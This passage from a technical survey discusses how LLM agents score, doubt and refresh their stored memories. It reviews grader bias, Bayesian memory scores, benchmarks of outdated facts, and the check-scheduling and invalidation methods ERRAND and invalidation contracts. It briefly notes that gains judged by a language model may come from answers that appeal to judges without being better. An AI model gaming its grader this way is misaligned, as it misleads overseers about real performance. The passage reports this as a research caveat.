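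The reference answers are another source of doubt. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found faults in 52.8% of the examples in an official subset of these questions, including ambiguous wording and wrong reference queries. After they corrected a random 100 of the 1,534 questions, the scores of 16 agents showed relative changes of between −7% and 31%. The agents' rankings before and after the corrections had a correlation of only 0.32. The faults affect both memory agents in the LUCID experiment, so their effects may partly cancel out, but a lead of 2.9 points might disappear if the answers were corrected. LUCID's precision also depends on these reference answers.

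### When no program can check the result

Asadolahi and colleagues suggest similar checks for other agents, such as whether a research agent's citations support its claims, whether code compiles, and whether the units in a calculation are consistent. They didn't test these. A customer-service agent's episodes would probably need several checks, each covering part of the result:

| Claim in the episode | Possible check | What remains uncertain |
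|---|---|---|
| The refund went through | Payment records | Whether it was due |
| The parcel was late | Courier's tracking data | Whether the scans were accurate |
| The customer qualified | Order date and refund rules | Whether an exception was fair |
| The conversation solved the problem | Whether the customer complained again | Whether they simply gave up |

A tactful apology or a well-written email is even harder to check. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare an answer that used memory with one that didn't, and credits the memory if the model prefers the first. On a test of following complicated instructions, this system scored 49.3 with a small model, compared with 46.8 for MemRL and 45.1 without memory. A language model also awarded those scores, so part of the gain could come from answers that appeal to such judges without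 being better.

Comparing two answers can nevertheless remove some of a grader's bias. If a grader approves right answers with probability $s$ and wrong ones with probability $\ell$, and memory changes the true success rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the approval rate changes by:

$$(s-\ell)(p_1-p_0)$$

Constant leniency therefore weakens the signal without reversing it, as long as the grader approves right answers more often than wrong ones. With the database agent's approval rates of 0.90 for right answers and 0.76 for wrong ones, a memory that raised the success rate by 10 percentage points would appear to raise it by only 1.4. Measuring this smaller change with the same relative precision would take about 50 times as many runs. The comparison also fails if the memory makes wrong answers more persuasive, because $\ell$ then changes.

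Xiong and colleagues suggest using the results of later tasks as ready-made labels for the memories that the agent used. This can reveal a memory that keeps leading to failures, but only if the later results are trustworthy. If the agent grades the later tasks too, its grading mistakes will carry over into the labels.

Human checks are expensive, but a few can go a long way. If a person examined 100 flagged episodes and found that 90 were wrong, the standard error of the precision would be 0.03. That would be enough to tell whether the checks clear most thresholds. For correcting failures, Wu and colleagues' system asks a stronger model first, then gives that model tools, and turns to an expert only if both attempts fail. On one set of factual questions, it used the expert in 23% of cases and scored 52.4%, almost the same as the 52.8% it scored when the expert handled every failure. (The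 expert was a stand-in, another language model, and the system had the correct answers to tell it when the cheaper help had failed.)

### Keeping uncertainty about each memory

A score can also mislead because it rests on too few results. One success in one attempt is weaker evidence than 97 in 100, but a success rate gives the first memory the higher score. A common remedy is to keep a beta distribution for each memory, which represents how plausible each possible success rate is. After $S$ successes and $F$ failures, starting with no preference, its mean and variance are:

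$$\mu = \frac{1+S}{2+S+F}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{3+S+F}$$

The memory with one success has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.24, while the one with 97 successes in 100 has a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.02. *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents through Bayesian Selection* (2025) uses this kind of distribution for each stored procedure and removes procedures that keep failing.

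Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, replace the counts with predictions, so that a memory's value can depend on the task. Their system, BEAM, works as follows:

1. A separate language model with a small trained addition reads the task and a candidate memory, then predicts values for $S$ and $F$.
2. The software draws a random value from each candidate's distribution, combines it with similarity, and selects up to three memories. An uncertain memory sometimes draws a high value, which gives the agent a chance to try it.
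3. After the task, a removal test for each selected memory gives its contribution, $A_i = R - R_{-i}$, where $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The software calculates a target value for each memory:

$$y_i = \lambda\,\frac{1+A_i}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{R+\bar R_i}{2}$$

5. Training adjusts the predictions to reduce $(y_i-\mu_i)^2 + \lambda_{\text{var}}\,\sigma_i^2$, along with two further terms that improve the ranking and remove evidence that conflicts with the target.

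Here $\bar R_i$ is the average result of the reruns that kept memory $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the memory's own contribution and the general success of the runs it was in.

Despite its name, BEAM trains a model to predict its beliefs instead of updating them by Bayes' rule. The term $\lambda_{\text{var}}\,\sigma_i^2$ favours a narrow distribution however few times the agent has tried the memory, so a narrow distribution doesn't reliably indicate plentiful evidence.

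The target also gives a memory some credit for being present. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a memory makes no difference to any run. On an easy task where every run succeeds, its target is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. On a hard task where every run fails, its target is 0.25. This may do little harm when BEAM ranks memories for the same task, but the value doesn't measure the memory's contribution.

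BEAM did well in tests of mathematics, science, philosophy, mixed exam questions and programming. The table shows average scores across the five:

| Model that did the tasks | No memory | MemRL | Best other system | BEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.5 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6 | 49.4 | 52.1 | 54.6 |

Some of that lead came from BEAM making three attempts at each task and having a judge pick the best. When Xu and colleagues gave three of the other systems the same help on two of the tests, BEAM still came first. BEAM was less accurate on all three tests where they had it choose memories by similarity alone. The paper gives no margins of error for the main results, and some differences are small. For example, BEAM's five-point lead in mathematics with DeepSeek amounts to three problems out of 60.

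Wu and colleagues do use Bayes' rule. Their system keeps a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each memory's benefit, and updates the mean after comparing the result with memory to the result without it:

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{\sigma^2 x + \sigma_n^2\,\mu}{\sigma^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

$x$ is the difference between the two results and $\sigma_n^2$ is the assumed noise. If a memory starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, and the noise is 1, one success on a task the agent failed without memory raises the mean to 0.33. Every memory in the prompt receives the same $x$, so the update can't distinguish useful memories from irrelevant ones. BEAM's reruns often can.

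BEAM learned from correct answers in these tests, so the tests show how it handles scarce evidence rather than biased grades. Uncertainty alone doesn't protect against bias. Suppose a memory always leads to a wrong answer, and the agent approves 76% of its wrong answers. After 100 uses, the counts would give the memory an estimated mean success rate of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.04, although its true success rate is zero. BEAM's reruns would remove some of that error, but the part of its target that rewards general success would add some back.

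Uninformative scores can produce the same false confidence. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) reports an example from a memory system in use, which modeled its trust in each of 37 sources with a beta distribution. The system recorded a reward of 0.5 for all 629 observations, so each counted as half a success and half a failure. Every source's mean stayed at its starting value of 0.5, but the standard deviation for a source with the average 17 observations would have fallen from 0.29 to 0.11.

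## Finding and correcting memories that have gone out of date

An accurate score can become wrong when circumstances change. When the postal strike ends, the shop has to correct both the high scores of its agent's refund episodes and the stored rule to refund every late parcel.

### How quickly a stored utility catches up

If ratings are accurate, the agent can correct a stored utility by continuing to use the memory. Under MemRL's update rule, each result moves the value a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward. If the value starts at $Q_0$ and the memory's average reward has changed to $v$, the expected value after $n$ uses is:

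$$\mathbb{E}[Q_n] = v + (1-\alpha)^n\,(Q_0 - v)$$

Suppose a refund episode has a utility of 0.9, but its average reward has fallen to 0.1 since the strike ended. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the expected utility is 0.82 after one use and 0.53 after six. It drops below 0.5 on the seventh use, to 0.48, and about six of those seven uses will probably go badly.

A larger step is faster but less stable. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, two uses would be enough, but a single unlucky result could halve a good memory's score. A plain success rate, like the one in *Memento-Skills*, adjusts much more slowly. A memory with 90 successes in 100 uses would need more than 100 further uses for its rate to fall below 0.5. An agent that keeps only the highest return it has seen would never lower the value.

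These corrections also depend on the agent still retrieving the memory. Suppose it chooses between three episodes:

| Episode | Stored utility | Average reward now |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Apology | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tracking information | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Tracking information scored badly during the strike because the parcels weren't moving. If the agent always uses the episode with the highest utility, it will switch from refunds to apologies after about seven uses. It may then go a long time without trying tracking information, which is now the best choice. Continued use corrects an overvalued memory, but the agent rarely uses an undervalued one, so there are no new results to correct it.

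Occasional trials would help. If the agent tried the tracking episode on one complaint in 20, the episode's utility would pass 0.5 after seven trials, or about 140 complaints. But trials have a downside, and in the tests of RoMeRL, a bonus for neglected memories also raised the scores of useless ones.

An engineer can see from a falling utility that something has changed, but not what. The text of the refund rule also stays the same, so the agent may still follow it whenever a search returns it.

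### Agents often leave settled rules unchecked

The agent could avoid some of those bad refunds by checking that the rule still applies. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents do this when they can check only a few memories.

Each agent inherited six one-line memories about a business and could look up the source records for two of them. According to one memory, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and was not to be used again. A newer record had withdrawn this prohibition, and any agent that looked up the memory would receive the newer record. Each agent then had to respond to a competitor's price cut, which made a discount tempting.

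Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI followed the outdated prohibition in 116 of 150 episodes. Their decisions depended almost entirely on which records they had looked up:

| What the agent's checks returned | Decisions that followed the current record |
|---|---|
| The current record on discounts | 32 of 32 |
| Only other records | 2 of 118 |

Some models may be better at both checking and deciding, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the checks caused the better decisions. Nakayashiki therefore replaced one of the agent's two lookups with the record on discounts. The agent was still limited to two records, but decisions that followed the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. When the prohibition was still in force, the same replacement made almost no difference, so the gain seems to come from what the record contained. The result was similar for ten further models, where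 decisions that followed the current record rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

The agents tended to check the wrong memories. They looked up the discount memory in 20% of episodes, whereas picking two of the six memories at random would have included it in 33%. When Nakayashiki replaced the prohibition in that memory with neutral text, the agents looked it up in 67% of episodes. The study doesn't establish why the prohibition discouraged checking.

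In a later test, agents looked up the discount memory more often when they could check more records, rising from 5% of episodes with one check to 17% with two, 42% with three and 89% with four. But four checks cover most of a six-memory store, and a shop's agent might have thousands of memories.

The replacement lookup isn't a practical remedy because someone has to know in advance which memory matters. In one test, a one-sentence instruction to prefer checking memories that state a limit on one of the available options worked just as well. Decisions that followed the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. However, the store contained only three such memories, and the one that was outdated applied to the most tempting option. In a store with dozens of valid limits, the same instruction might use up the budget for checks on rules that haven't changed.

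The experiment also doesn't show how often rules go out of date in practice. If they rarely change, it may be sensible to leave most of them unchecked.

### Acting on an old map with the new one in view

The outdated prohibition made agents too cautious, but an outdated assurance of safety can be more dangerous. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested this with a game in which an agent crosses a frozen lake of 64 squares and dies if it steps into a hole. The agent's memory had one line per square, marking it safe or dangerous. They then changed some squares, making about 14% of the lines wrong, and gave the agent the whole current map as text.

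The table shows how often the agents died when the changes came in clusters. In the last column, the model first compared its memory with the map and removed the lines it judged outdated:

| Model | No memory | Old memory | Filtered memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

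Outdated memories made every model less safe, even though the prompt contained the correct information. With GPT-4o, fatal runs lasted an average of 8.5 steps and successful ones 14.5, which suggests that the agent often walked directly into a hole its memory marked as safe. Because the map already contained everything the agent needed, the test measures the harm from outdated memories but is a poor measure of the benefit of good ones.

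Filtering is less reliable when the current map is an image. Sun and Zhang scored how well models identified outdated lines using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses outdated lines or flags correct ones. GLM-5.1 and the three models from closed providers averaged above 0.88 when the map was given as text. When the same grids were given as images, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.887 and GLM-5.1 only 0.067. With images, GLM-5.1 flagged 4.5% of the lines that called a square "safe" when it had become a hole and 5.0% when the square was still safe, so the image had almost no influence on its judgements.

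Better detection doesn't always prevent bad decisions. In the text version, GPT-4o's success rate with perfect labels for the outdated lines was within two percentage points of its rate with its own labels. On a map this small, most of the remaining failures seem to come from choosing poor routes.

### When the store contains both versions

Sometimes the agent has already received the new information but still has the old version in its store. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) isolates this problem with 892 facts from the public database Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, including people's employers, sports teams and political offices.

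The store receives every version of each fact in order, so a wrong answer can't be due to missing information. Each question asks for a fact's current value without stating that value, for example which team a named player belongs to now. The old and new statements both name the player, so they match the question about equally well. The dates in Wikidata determine which answer is right, and the scoring separates outdated answers from answers about the wrong fact.

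Ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of the 468 test questions. Possible repairs include using timestamps to choose the newest match, or overwriting the old version when a new one arrives. Overwriting requires the software to recognise that two statements describe the same fact, which is harder when one says "Marcelo Ebrard" and the next just "Ebrard". The table shows the results when statements always used full names and when later ones used a short form wherever possible:

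| Method | Current version first, full names | Current version first, short names | Old and new versions both in top five, full names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 11.1% | 97.4% |
| Newest of the closest matches | 92.5% | 73.7% | 97.4% |
| Overwrite, match by similarity | 85.9% | 51.3% | 13.7% |
| Overwrite, match exact names | 97.2% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Match names approximately in questions, keep everything | 98.9% | 83.1% | 99.8% |
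| Match names approximately in questions and statements, overwrite | 98.9% | 83.1% | 0.0% |

Timestamps improve the ranking but leave the old version in the prompt. Overwriting removes the old version, provided the matching works. Exact names work almost perfectly until people start using short forms, as they would in most conversations. Approximate matching copes much better, especially if the software also uses it to work out which person or organisation a question is about. (The questions always contained full names, which made that step easier than it might be in practice.)

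The last two methods show why the top result alone is a poor measure of freshness. With full names, they returned the same first statement for every question and differed only in the other four. Murshed gave all five statements to a language model and measured how often it answered correctly:

| Model and prompt | Everything kept | Old versions overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | 32.7% | 98.3% |
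| GLM-4.6, no dates | 68.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, years shown | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6, years shown | 95.7% | 97.2% |

The first statement was always the same, so the differences of 65.6 and 29.5 percentage points must come from the other four statements. Choosing the newest match had a similar problem. It doubled the share of questions where the current version came first, but when the prompt had no dates, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%.

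Showing the year of each statement removed nearly all of the difference with almost no overhead, so the shop should probably try that first. Dates were less useful in Nakayashiki's study, where showing when each source last changed did not measurably direct agents to the memory that mattered. This is probably because those agents still had to use a check to find out what had changed, whereas here the prompt already contained both values.

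The newest-match method depends on timestamps, while overwriting depends on the order in which statements arrive. When Murshed shuffled the timestamps, the newest-match method fell from 92.5% to 48.4%, but overwriting was unaffected. When the statements arrived in the wrong order, overwriting with exact names fell from 97.2% to 47.2%, and the newest-match method was unaffected. The newest-match method also scored only 53.3% on facts with three or more versions, because the two closest matches could both be old.

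A smaller test of 150 facts found faults in memory systems that developers already use. Graphiti marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its default search did not use those marks. It returned the current version first for only 34.7% of questions, compared with 83.3% when the search put valid facts first. An older release of Mem0 sometimes attached the newest statement's identifier to an entry without updating the entry's text. The identifier was current in 91.3% of its top results, but only 57.3% had current text. An engineer tracing an action through those identifiers would reach the wrong conclusion, which is another reason to log the exact text the agent read.

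Letting a language model decide what to delete is also risky. *StaleBench* includes a version of ERASE, a method in which a model reviews the stored facts closest to each new statement and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. When GLM-4.6 made the decisions, the search ranked the current version of the fact first for 95.3% of questions. Qwen2.5-14B also deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention, and for 13% of questions the search returned no version of the fact at all. Marking a fact as outdated is safer than deleting it because an engineer can undo a mistake. It also preserves the evidence for why the agent acted on the old fact.

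### Training an agent to keep its notes current

An agent that keeps a single block of notes has a different problem, because it must choose what to keep each time it rewrites them. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested such an agent on 78 questions about facts that changed during real conversations. The agent read one conversation at a time, kept up to 300 characters of notes, and answered from the notes alone. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly with the full conversations, but 77% from its notes.

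In a test of 25 questions with GPT-4.1 mini, increasing the history from about two conversations to 48 lowered accuracy from 68% to 28%. Giving the agent 24 times as much room for notes didn't obviously help, since accuracy stayed at 28%.

Some of these errors involve lost facts rather than outdated ones. When asked where Rachel had moved, for example, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her. Every question was about a fact that had changed, so the test doesn't show whether agents lose updated facts more often than unchanged ones.

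Patel also built a training environment that rewards answers containing the current value:

$$r = r_{\text{cur}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{stale}}$$

Here $r_{\text{cur}}$ is 1 if the answer gives the current value and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{stale}}$ is −1 if it gives an old value and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The reported training used only $r_{\text{cur}}$ and updated the weights of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on artificial conversations in which facts changed.

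On the artificial conversations, the average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97. On the real ones, the number of correct answers rose from 7 to 13 out of 78 (9.0% to 16.7%). This is encouraging because the model had not trained on those questions, but the gain is only six answers and comes from a single run.

### Deciding which facts to recheck

Timestamps, overwriting and better notes help only if the agent has received the new information. If the courier changes its rules without telling anyone, the store will contain only the old rules. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) describes a system that estimates how likely each stored fact is to have changed and decides whether to use an action to check it.

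ERRAND treats a fact as being in one of two states: as recorded, or changed. A fact that matches its record changes at a rate of $\lambda$ per step, and a changed one returns to its recorded value at a rate of $\mu$. If $q(t)$ is the probability that the fact has changed, then after a further $\Delta$ steps without a check it is:

$$q(t+\Delta) = q^{\infty} + \big(q(t)-q^{\infty}\big)\,e^{-(\lambda+\mu)\Delta}, \qquad q^{\infty} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}$$

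Suppose the agent has just confirmed a fact, so $q$ is 0. With $\lambda$ = 0.02 and $\mu$ = 0.01, the long-run probability $q^{\infty}$ is 0.67. After 30 steps:

$$q = 0.67 \times \big(1-e^{-0.03\times 30}\big) \approx 0.40$$

The probability levels off at 0.67 because some changes reverse, as when a strike ends. A memory that depends on several facts is more likely to be out of date. If it depends on three independent facts, each with a 0.40 chance of having changed, the chance that at least one has changed is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78.

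A high probability of change isn't enough to justify a check. If the agent is almost certain that a memory is wrong, it can stop using it without checking. ERRAND values a check at:

$$\min\{\,q\,\ell,\ (1-q)\,g\,\}$$

The loss from using the memory after it has changed is $\ell$, and $g$ is the benefit lost by withholding it when it is still right. Suppose that following an outdated courier rule costs the shop £24 and ignoring a valid one costs £8:

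| Probability of change | Expected cost of using the rule | Expected cost of ignoring it | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | £1.20 | £7.60 | £1.20 |
| 0.25 | £6.00 | £6.00 | £6.00 |
| 0.40 | £9.60 | £4.80 | £4.80 |
| 0.95 | £22.80 | £0.40 | £0.40 |

The check is most valuable at 0.25, where using the rule and ignoring it are equally bad. ERRAND then gives more weight to memories the agent uses often and to answers that will stay useful for longer. It checks a memory only if the value per action is above a threshold, which rises when the checking budget runs low.

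The agent also learns from its ordinary work. If it follows the courier's rule and the claim succeeds, it has confirmed the rule without a separate check, so separate checks can go to facts it rarely comes across. When a check finds a change, ERRAND stores a new version and keeps the old one. If there is another strike, the agent can then restore the earlier rule instead of learning it again.

Wu and colleagues tested ERRAND in a simulated world where paths closed, settings changed and prices moved. The agent began with 26 correct memories and worked for 2,000 steps. Without any checks, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that needed a memory that was still correct, but on only 6.3% of those that needed one that had gone out of date.

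With up to 12 checking actions per 100 steps, ERRAND had an overall success rate of 71.9%, compared with 61.9% for a system that checked doubtful memories without considering whether each check was worth making, and 51.1% with no checks. Without the limit, ERRAND used 11.0% of its steps for checking and the other system used 70.7%, but the other system's success rate was still 4.5 points below ERRAND's rate with the limit.

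ERRAND's lead was much smaller (57.8% against 56.0%) on a second measure, which counted only the occasions when the agent used a memory. This suggests that much of the benefit came from not using outdated memories.

The method also needs good estimates of the probability of change. Success fell by 13.0 points with uncalibrated estimates and by 5.0 points with estimates that assumed changes never reversed. In a second simulated world, checking facts on a fixed timetable based on their typical lifetimes had a success rate of 68.3% at first, but this fell to 46.7% when the real rate of change no longer matched the timetable. ERRAND's success rate stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%.

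All the memories in these tests came from a prepared briefing and contained facts that were easy to check. Wu and colleagues haven't tested ERRAND on experience an agent gathers itself, which may be harder to recheck. For example, an episode in which a customer was happy with a refund contains no obvious fact to look up.

### Services that announce when advice expires

Checking whether a memory is out of date is much easier if the service that supplied the information reports when that information changes. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (Wu and Canedo, 2026) proposes a way to do this for advice that agents store after an error. For example, a payment service might reject a request and reply that it needs a particular promotional code. The agent saves the code to avoid repeating the error, but the service later replaces it.

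Under an invalidation contract, the service supplies extra information that the agent's software uses to keep its store current:

1. With each suggested fix, the service indicates whether the agent may store it and which table of data it depends on.
2. Every reply includes the current version number of each table.
3. When a table changes, the service also lists the rows that changed.
4. The agent's software deletes the fixes that depend on those rows and keeps the rest.

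The list of rows matters because many entries in a table may still be correct. In tests with seven models, deleting only the fixes from changed rows had a precision of 1.00, meaning every deleted fix was out of date. Clearing the whole table usually had a precision of about 0.25, so about three of every four deleted fixes were still good. On four models, clearing the table lowered first-attempt success on an unrelated payment task from 66.7% to zero, and deleting by row restored it.

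The service identified the changed row and the software followed its instructions, which makes the perfect precision less impressive. The tests used two artificial services that always reported changes accurately. If a real service failed to update a version number, the agent would keep the outdated fix with no warning.

A valid fix also saves nothing if the model doesn't apply it. Wu and Canedo express this as:

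$$\text{realized savings} = \text{validity} \times \text{compliance}$$

Validity is the share of stored fixes that are still correct after a change, and compliance is the share that the model applies on its first attempt. Given the same information from the service, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 100% compliance and Claude Sonnet 5 had 11%. Sonnet 5 usually did not add a field that was missing from the original request, even when the fix required it.

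Deleting by row used 29% to 33% fewer tokens than having no memory on four models, but only 8.7% fewer on Sonnet 5. Much of the saving came from memory alone. Haiku 4.5 saved 22.3% without deleting anything and 32.5% when deleting by row. A shop could use the same approach for its refund policy, since it controls both the policy and the agent, but it should first test whether its model applies stored fixes.

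### Correcting the score as well as the fact

Repeated use is the only repair in this section that changes a memory's stored utility, the score that the agent keeps for it. Timestamps, overwriting, filtering, ERRAND's checks and invalidation contracts help the agent find, replace or avoid outdated facts, and *Supersede* trains the model that records facts.

This can cause trouble when the agent writes a corrected fact into an old entry. Suppose it replaces the strike rule with the shop's normal refund rule but leaves the utility at 0.9, which came from results under the strike rule. If the average reward under the normal rule is 0.3 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the utility will take 11 uses to fall below 0.5. It would be safer to give the new version the standard starting value and keep the old score with the old version, in case there is another strike.

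A score can also go out of date even when every fact in the episode is still true. Suppose the shop changes its agent's reward to include the cost of refunds. An old episode records that a parcel was late, that the agent refunded £24, and that the customer gave the top rating. A recheck would confirm all of this, and no newer version would exist, but the stored score of 1 would be wrong under the new reward.

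If the episode lists the rating and the refund separately, software can recalculate the score immediately, much as an agent with successor features can change its reward weights. With a penalty of 0.05 per pound refunded, the new score would be 1 − 0.05 × 24 = −0.2. If the agent saved only the final score, it would have to lower that score gradually through further use, which could lead to more refunds.
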